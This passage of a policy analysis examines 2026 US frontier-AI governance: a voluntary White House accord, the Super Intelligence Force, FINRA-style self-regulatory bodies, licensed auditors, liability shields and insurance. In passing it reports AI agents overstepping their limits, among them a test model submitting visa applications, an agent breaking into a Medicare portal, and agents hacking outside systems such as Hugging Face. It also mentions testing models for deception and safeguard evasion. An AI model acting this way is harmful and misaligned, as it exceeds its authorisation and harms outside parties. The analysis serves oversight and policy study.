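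The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They allowed for legislation, stating that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps".

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, but it mostly concerns how a company supervises itself. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities. Suppose a company's controls detect that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, and its auditor confirms that the controls work. The company must then withhold the model only if its own directors consider the ability a problem to fix. The Seoul commitments were stricter on this point.

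The signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

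*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft. According to the reports, the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat beside him at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Huang then helped win support from other executives. The reports rely on anonymous sources, but several people confirmed the story to each outlet. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. The accord fits Meta's earlier position because it doesn't require government review before release, which the company opposes.

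Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes his explanation for relying on the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But his Commerce Department had tested Fable and GPT-5.6 a few months earlier.

### The Super Intelligence Force

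Trump initially suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, and two other administration officials, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gives it until 12 February 2027, or 120 days, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members agreed to ask the President's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on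 the accord.

Michael is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It might shorten delays like the one after the Medicare breach, but only once a company has noticed the problem. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic earlier in the year, according to Kahn, so the company may be reluctant to tell him more than it has to.

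The accord came without dates. On 3 December, the White House published a set of deadlines that the six signatories had agreed with the force, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
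| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and review whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them. Most of the targets would be easy to verify, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, but meeting them would show little about the quality of the work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would check.

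### Who does which task

The table applies the five tasks of rulemaking to the three main parts of this arrangement.

| Task | June order and testing framework | Export controls on Fable and Mythos | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The President, for cyber risk only | Commerce Department, case by case | The companies and the President |
| Write the standard | NSA and other agencies, in secret | Nobody, before the controls took effect | Each company |
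| Check compliance | Federal agencies, if the company volunteers | CAISI | The company's staff, an auditor it hires and its board |
| Punish breaches | Nobody | Commerce Department, by requiring a licence | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Revise the rule | NSA for the threshold, the President for the order | Commerce Department | The signatories |

The government has the most power in the column with no written standard. In the other two, the NSA or the companies write standards, but nobody can punish a company for ignoring them. A signatory that breaks the accord might still face an export order, a lost contract or a hostile speech from the President. Bove notes that Anthropic had particular reason to worry in June because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors knew the government could switch off its models.

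Such pressure can make companies cooperate without making them careful. In the example of two companies racing to release a model, rushing the tests was worth an extra $1 billion. Suppose a suspension costs a company $4 billion. If officials suspend half of the companies that rush and none of the careful ones, rushing has an expected cost of $2 billion, so it doesn't pay. But if officials also suspend 40% of careful companies, because they misjudge the models or dislike the companies' leaders, testing in full lowers a company's risk of suspension by only 10 percentage points. That saves it an expected $0.4 billion, less than it would gain by rushing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why unpredictable penalties are a practical problem as well as unfair, since a company may find it more useful to stay on good terms with the White House than to improve its tests.

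### Speed, participation and a base for law

Defenders of this approach can point to its speed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the government's request became public, and the accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in roughly a week. Johnson told reporters that earlier proposals from a House task force were already "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". The White House also argues in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that working with companies lets it protect national security without stifling them the way it thinks Biden's approach did.

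The accord also brought together companies that disagree about whether to slow AI development. Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from calls to do so, while Amodei is one of the most prominent people making them. Some of the companies would probably not have signed a demanding text. But an agreement that everyone can accept may require little that they weren't already doing, and Microsoft and Amazon still did not join.

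Critics consider the missing penalties a fatal weakness. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger to the public. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee might have helped those warnings reach the directors, but this would have made a difference only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

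The best argument for the accord is that it could prepare the way for a law. By the time Congress acts, the companies may have audit teams and some experience of what auditors can find. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks to become standards that companies feel obliged to meet. The signatories and the administration disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

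Until Congress acts, the arrangement depends on the president. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office. In June, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo" what it had dismantled. The next president could cancel the June order and disband the SI Force just as quickly.

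## A self-regulatory organisation supervised by government

An industry body can write rules without leaving industry to police itself alone if the body has legal power and a government agency supervises it. In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary all supported versions of this idea, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

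### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but a brokerage firm can't trade securities in the United States without joining it. According to Thomas, it has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the SEC. The money comes from fees on the industry.

FINRA's rules cover how brokers treat customers, supervise staff, keep records and guard against fraud. For a major change, the public comments on a draft and the SEC decides whether to approve it, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

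FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that in 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and later extended the arrangement to brokers who traded elsewhere. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' decisions, alter their rules and enforce the law directly. FINRA is therefore less self-regulating than the term "self-regulatory organisation" suggests. Congress has also used supervised self-regulation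 for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### Three designs for AI

Thomas proposed a government-supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which describes a standards body modelled on FINRA. At the end of that month, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) filled in many of the details the other proposals had left open.

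| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of frontier models, at first those trained with 10²⁶ operations | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Developers of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, until the supervisor changes the test |
| Board | Independent and industry directors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority of two or three seats |
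| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government | New agency in Commerce, built from part of CAISI |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Levy on sellers of computing power |
| First checks | Annual audit of whether a company followed its own framework | Voluntary tests up to 30 days before release | Compulsory tests before deployment, plus audits of training and monitoring |

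The designs differ on who decides which companies are members. Hassabis would let the new body choose the benchmarks that determine this. Thomas gives the decision to the supervisor because members both bear the costs and vote on the rules, so existing members have a reason to set the membership criteria in their own favour.

### The board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A public governor can't have a significant business relationship with a member firm. Thomas wants a similar independent majority for AI, but in April he also wanted every member company to have a seat. With 12 companies and a two-seat independent majority, the board would have 26 people. By July, he had switched to elected industry seats. Five of those and seven independents would keep the same margin on a board of 12, and no single company would be guaranteed a vote.

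Hassabis wants leading technical experts to fill the independent seats. But Thomas would leave the technical work to staff and look for governors who are good at challenging powerful companies, people "closer to the profile of an activist investor than an eminent academic".

Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas hopes this process will select people the industry respects, but it would also let three of the five industry governors on the 12-member board block anyone they thought too strict.

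Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This is meant to protect them from a president, who can already dismiss the heads of the supervising agency.

### Drafting and changing the rules

The body's technical staff would draft the rules with help from engineers lent by the companies. Once the rules satisfied the statute, though, the members would have little reason to want more. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He expects companies would rather draft a rule than have one imposed on them.

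Thomas combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard on a specific matter, but he says it can't impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit the subjects it could address, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes.

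The threat works only if the supervisor could write a competent rule itself, so the government still needs much of the expertise that the private body was supposed to provide. The SEC has long supervised private regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security-clearance arrangements to judge whether a model is a cyber or biological threat. CAISI has more of the technical expertise, and Thomas would separate its testing work from the standards institute that houses it and make that work the core of the supervisor.

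### The private nondelegation doctrine

The US Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can hand to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private organisations can help regulate others only if public officials keep the final authority. An industry body can draft a binding rule, but the rule can't take effect without government approval. According to Thomas, some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit the rule.

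The doctrine also affects punishments. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in an early ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Frazier notes that an AI body could have comparable power, because blocking a model might cost its developer billions of dollars.

He sees a dilemma. If government has too little control, a private body exercises public power without enough accountability, but more control brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Thomas's own proposals show the difficulty. In April, he wanted updates to tests to take effect immediately, as minor rule changes do at FINRA, but in July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules. Staff might call a harder test a minor update, but a company that could no longer sell its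 model would have a good reason to argue in court that the test was a new rule.

Frazier would divide the work of developing standards and running tests among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. The government would make any decision to punish a company or suspend a model, or an agency would review it before it took effect. This arrangement is easier to defend constitutionally, but a general-purpose model might have to satisfy several bodies, and it is unclear which existing agency would handle a model that acts outside its developer's control.

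The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, raises a broader objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires, and that the SEC's power to approve rules does not fix this. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA. If courts accepted it, an AI body with the same structure would probably be struck down too.

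### Tests and penalties

Google's plan would at first mostly add an outside auditor to what the leading companies already do. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and the auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before a major release, the company would attest that it had done so. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, and companies could correct problems before the report was final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public would not see the results. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. Audits against common technical standards would come later.

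Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would begin by testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that they were deceiving people or getting around their safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before release in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the process was reliable, or by when. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

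Thomas's version would oversee more of a company's internal work than the others. Examiners would audit how the company selected data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Models used only by the company's own staff would also have to pass safety tests. This requirement matters because a rule about public releases might not cover training and evaluation activity, which OpenAI was reviewing when it found the Medicare breach.

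When examiners found a violation, they would first try to agree on a remedy with the company. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would concentrate on suspensions and large fines. Each company would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off on tests. A licensed officer would have a personal reason to refuse an unsafe release and a qualification that other employers would recognise.

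### Paying for it

Thomas thinks good AI engineers would cost about $1 million a year each. A staff of 300 would cost $300 million, less than a quarter of FINRA's budget. The computing power for large tests would cost extra.

He would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would then cover foreign and open-weight models running on American servers, and no single developer could threaten to withhold its fees. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models, so some of the regulated companies would still handle the money.

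### Foreign and open-weight models

Google, Hassabis and Thomas all want foreign models to follow the rules. Thomas would not let foreign developers vote or sit on the board, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

The law would forbid American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model with secret weights until the body had certified it. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because the developer may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would make the company that deploys the model in the United States responsible for having it tested. To avoid repeated work, the supervisor could keep a register of models it had cleared at public expense. The deploying company would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

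Thomas accepts that a determined person could still get a foreign model, but expects the rules to reach most business use, which he thinks accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. The rules would do less about criminals, who can run downloaded weights on their own machines. As a longer-term answer, Google proposes that governments recognise one another's tests.

### One rule from draft to enforcement

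A rule about biological weapons shows how the parts of Thomas's design would fit together. The dates and scores below are invented.

1. In January, the supervisor sees evidence that new models are giving novices useful help in the laboratory. It asks the industry body for a rule within 90 days.
2. The body's staff write a draft with biologists and engineers on loan from three companies. Any model that scores above 60% on a biology test must go through a trial with human novices, and its safeguards must survive a simulated attack before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff.
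3. The industry governors want to raise the threshold to 75%. The independent governors outvote them.
4. The supervisor publishes the draft for comment, then approves it in June. It now binds every member.
5. By September, most new models score above 60%, including some that give novices little real help. The staff replace the test with a harder one. They treat this as a minor change, which takes effect at once unless the supervisor suspends it.
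6. In November, a developer's model scores above the threshold. The company runs the trial but gives its own engineers the model before testing the safeguards. An examiner discovers this during an audit.
7. The company argues that internal use was part of its testing. Talks fail, and the body orders closer monitoring. The company can appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.
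8. If the supervisor thinks the penalty is too light, it can bring its own case to suspend or fine the company.

The rule takes about five months to adopt, which is quick for legislation, but a developer may release a new model in that time. The process therefore relies heavily on the fast change in step 5, the part most exposed to a constitutional challenge.

### A dozen members instead of 3,000

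FINRA can ban one of its 3,000 members without much effect on the market. The dozen or so members of an AI body would include some of the richest companies in the world. Banning one could shut off a model that millions of people and many government offices use, so the company might reasonably doubt that the body would do it. Smaller penalties, such as delaying one model, would be more believable.

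To keep such powerful members in check, Thomas relies on independent governors, strong whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to step in. Members would also have a reason to report one another, because companies that can comply with a rule more cheaply than their rivals gain when the body enforces it. But if a rule is expensive for all of them, they share an interest in leaving it weak.

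### What FINRA's failures suggest

In the early 1990s, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, economists found that dealers on Nasdaq, then run by FINRA's predecessor, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths for many leading shares. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one-eighth. The SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board, with seats reserved for the public.

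The scandal is relevant to AI because the dealers' own association failed to stop them from keeping prices high. If the antitrust exemption Thomas wants for safety cooperation were too broad, a dozen competitors could use safety meetings to agree on prices or release dates.

The second failure involved Bernie Madoff, a broker whose enormous investment fraud lasted until 2008. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas argues that such a fraud would be harder to hide among a dozen companies than among thousands. But Madoff was prominent and had once chaired Nasdaq, so obscurity doesn't explain why nobody stopped him. The SEC also missed the fraud, so a government agency wouldn't necessarily do better.

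Thomas says the SEC has repeatedly reviewed the model and decided that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its known weaknesses. That counts in the model's favour, although the SEC was judging a system it helps to run.

### Rules that keep competitors out

Established companies could use their seats to put newcomers at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a heavy certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, similarly warns in *Fear Itself* (2026) that companies can use safety to shield themselves from competition.

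Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. These replies address cost fairly well, but the content of the rules less well. Suppose the body required every developer to scan users' requests for signs of weapons work. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but one that publishes its weights can't monitor the copies other people run, however much it spends. The rule might be justified, but companies that sell access to closed models would profit from it and would have helped to write it. Thomas relies on the supervisor and on public comments to catch rules that exclude competitors without making anyone safer.

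### Whether public law should come first

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) draws on the history of finance to argue the Roosevelt Institute's case that a self-regulatory body can't replace public oversight of AI, though he accepts that it could play a small part. He also fears that Congress could lock in a system that benefits a few existing companies and their investors at the public's expense.

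Thomas would agree with part of this, since his design needs a statute and an agency that can overrule the industry. They differ over how much the private body should do. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages, including high pay, industry funding and quicker procedures. He prefers a private body because Congress has never given an agency all of them together. It has granted some of them, however. Some bank regulators are funded by fees and pay more than the civil service scale, though they don't pay engineers $1 million a year.

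Google would have the FARO deal with national security dangers and leave jobs, privacy and children's safety to other laws. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. A narrow remit is easier to staff and test, but Congress should not treat the other issues as settled because of it.

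### Independence and access

Three authors at the Council on Foreign Relations, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, think a FINRA-style body could work if Congress settles its design first. They compare industry funding of such a body to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors helps, but they warn that those governors can gradually develop conflicts of interest too.

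They would fund three jobs separately. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be a separate function. Thomas's levy would not meet this condition because it funds the whole body from the AI business. Neutral money would probably have to come from Congress or charities, which would bring back the unstable budgets that industry funding was meant to avoid.

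Independence also does little good without access to the models. Outside testers currently need a company's permission, which is given for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A statute could require companies to give access, but the test results might be dangerous. A report on how to make a model attack a power grid would interest foreign spies, and a body with early access to every leading model would be one of their best targets. The public could not judge the body's work if all of it were classified, but if the body avoided sensitive tests, the government might first learn about a dangerous ability from an enemy.

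### From a federal plan to a private one

The idea reached the White House in July. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, described a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would answer to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set the standards. Banks are potential victims of AI-assisted hacking, so they might push for stricter rules than developers would choose. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but its funding and tests were still undecided.

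Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李 attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's later reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

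OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that would have no government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

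SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it should run tests itself or how it would share the work with CAISI. They did not expect its first evaluations to include Meta. A model that reached SAFA's thresholds might later fall under its standards, but no law would require the developer to comply.

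The September accord, signed five days after that report, overlaps with SAFA's intended work, because its signatories also agreed to develop safety standards together. By early December, Congress had not created a supervised body. Thomas suggests a partial substitute that would not require a new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protected the companies from antitrust claims. CAISI could approve the standards the companies wrote, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that ignored them, although a company that didn't need government contracts could still stay out.

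## Licensed private auditors, liability and insurance

Several proposals would have government license competing private firms to check AI developers and let each developer choose among them, whereas a stockbroker that finds FINRA slow or expensive can't switch to a competitor. The proposals are closely tied to liability and insurance, because a developer that passes an audit may have a stronger position in court or pay a lower premium.

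### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, divide the work between government and a new industry of private regulators. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the plan would regulate. It would work as follows:

1. Government sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a general principle.
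2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator writes technical requirements, monitors the developer and can fine it.
5. Government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The developer would be buying continuous supervision. Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on strictness, since all of them must achieve the required outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope this market will attract investors and engineers to build better tools for supervising AI. They doubt that public agencies would build such tools even if they could hire the engineers.

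For biological weapons, government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant the licences, at first using a broad principle that the tests must justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers can't use the model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and could add specific scores as they learned more.

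The plan could also work across borders without a treaty. In an example about facial recognition, Canada licenses seven private regulators, Japan accepts six of them and the United Arab Emirates accepts four. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all three, while each government still decides which methods it trusts.

The approach works best where officials can judge private regulators by counting failures, as they can with car crashes. Catastrophes are too rare for that. If strict supervision leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and lax supervision leaves 1%, the lax regulator still has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the strict one. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, so government would still need people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

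### Legal protection in return for an audit

Hadfield and Clark would make supervision compulsory, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make it voluntary. To encourage developers to take part, it would protect certified developers from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. To be certified, a developer would have to meet a private body's safety and security standards, which would demand more than ordinary care, and pass an audit every year. A government commission would license the private bodies.

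The protection would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or to claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes. A company would also remain liable for its own use of a model, so the protection would probably not have covered OpenAI when its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A phone company doesn't have to compensate victims of fraud committed over its lines. But a developer can train its model to refuse a dangerous request, and a phone company has no similar control over a call. Ball also fears that judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set back the American industry.

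Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money that US tort cases pay out. Ball contrasts this with the federal programme for vaccine injuries, where they receive about 85%. But that programme pays victims, while his outline contains no fund for people hurt through the misuse of a certified model. They could still sue the person who misused it, but that person might be a criminal with no money.

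### How California's bill changed

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have had the Attorney General choose private certifiers. Certification would have protected a model's developer, and any business or person using the model, from almost all claims for injury or property damage.

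The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer under the bill unless the misconduct was intentional. Business groups complained that the bill's terms were vague, and consumer lawyers objected that it took away victims' rights.

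Fathom sponsored the bill. It expected to qualify as a certifier and thought only a handful of other organisations would. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal, and Andrew Freedman, Hadfield's co-author on the role of markets, is its chief executive. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but Fathom could have earned fees from the system it was asking the state to create.

The legal benefit shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The table also includes an Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe.

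| Proposal or law | What the developer gains | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A defence against claims for injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, changes agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that it took due care | Evidence to the contrary |
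| Ohio bill | A presumption that it took reasonable care | Evidence to the contrary |
| SB 813 as enacted, September 2026 | A court can take the audit into account | The audit never settles the case by itself |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the law may give developers little that they didn't already have.

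The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which developers are not required to hire. The agency must consider the auditors' expertise, methods and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

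### The auditor registry

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which covers a wider group of auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody can sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

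Auditors must use "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Few exist for frontier models, so an auditor may mostly be checking a company against its own safety framework. An earlier draft of SB 813 might have helped fill this gap. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft would have set up a state commission on AI standards and let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law includes neither provision, but the agency must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

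The auditor's report must describe any failings, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state whether the company followed its internal safety rules. It must also list important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The auditor must give the report to the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

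### What outside evaluators can see

Until such laws take effect, outside evaluators need a company's permission. METR had a month with unreleased models at four companies, which was long enough for substantial testing, but evaluators also need company records and interviews to learn what warnings employees gave their managers and how staff use a model internally.

Relying on the company under investigation for money and tools can also be a problem. METR investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A small nonprofit might struggle to pay that much itself, so the credits made a deeper investigation possible. OpenAI also supplied the model METR used, which was from the same family as one involved in the attack. Repeating part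 of the analysis with a rival's model would be one way to check whether the choice of model affected the findings.

### The company pays and chooses

Commercial auditors have a stronger conflict of interest, because they want the company to hire them again. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. California's final laws address only part of this problem. An IVO can charge market rates, and its fee can't depend on the result, but a company might still not rehire a strict auditor.

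AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own work. They can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, had a major role in the matter under audit as an employee of the company. Earlier drafts would have made auditors wait a year after an audit before taking a job with the company. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

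One remedy is for a public agency to assign an auditor at random from a list and pay it a fixed fee collected from developers, so that the auditor has no client to please. But this would eliminate the price competition that Hadfield and Clark want, and the agency would need several firms with the right skills and security. With only two or three on the list, a company could guess which auditor it would get and try to win favor with all of them.

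Ball relies on the threat that government can revoke the licence of a private body that ignores violations, which would strip all of its clients of their legal protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and B's model then causes a major harm. A could lose its protection too, so it has a reason to avoid a certifier known for being lax. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. But closing a certifier with more clients would cause more disruption, so officials may hesitate to do it. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market.

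Gadinis would separate the people who write the standard from those who audit against it. A certifier that writes its own standard can attract clients by making it easier to meet, and an independent board would prevent that. The board would not stop an auditor from checking less carefully, as Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows, so it would work better if auditors were assigned at random or a public inspector repeated some of the audits.

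### When an insurer would reduce risk

An insurer has a different incentive from an auditor, because it loses money when its client causes harm. But insurance can make the client less careful, since the insurer will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard.

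An insurer can make an AI company pay part of each loss, charge it more for risky practices, inspect its work or refuse to insure it. It can also pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Insurers in other industries have had mixed results with these methods. Some enforced safety codes and lobbied for stricter laws, while others charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information.

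Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because those people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Developers are also racing for market share, and he thinks many of their founders are overconfident, so an insurer with its own money at risk might be more cautious.

The market probably won't insure against AI catastrophes by itself, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout would require a few leading developers to buy cover for these risks, ideally from a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), as nuclear utilities do. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would then stay within the company.

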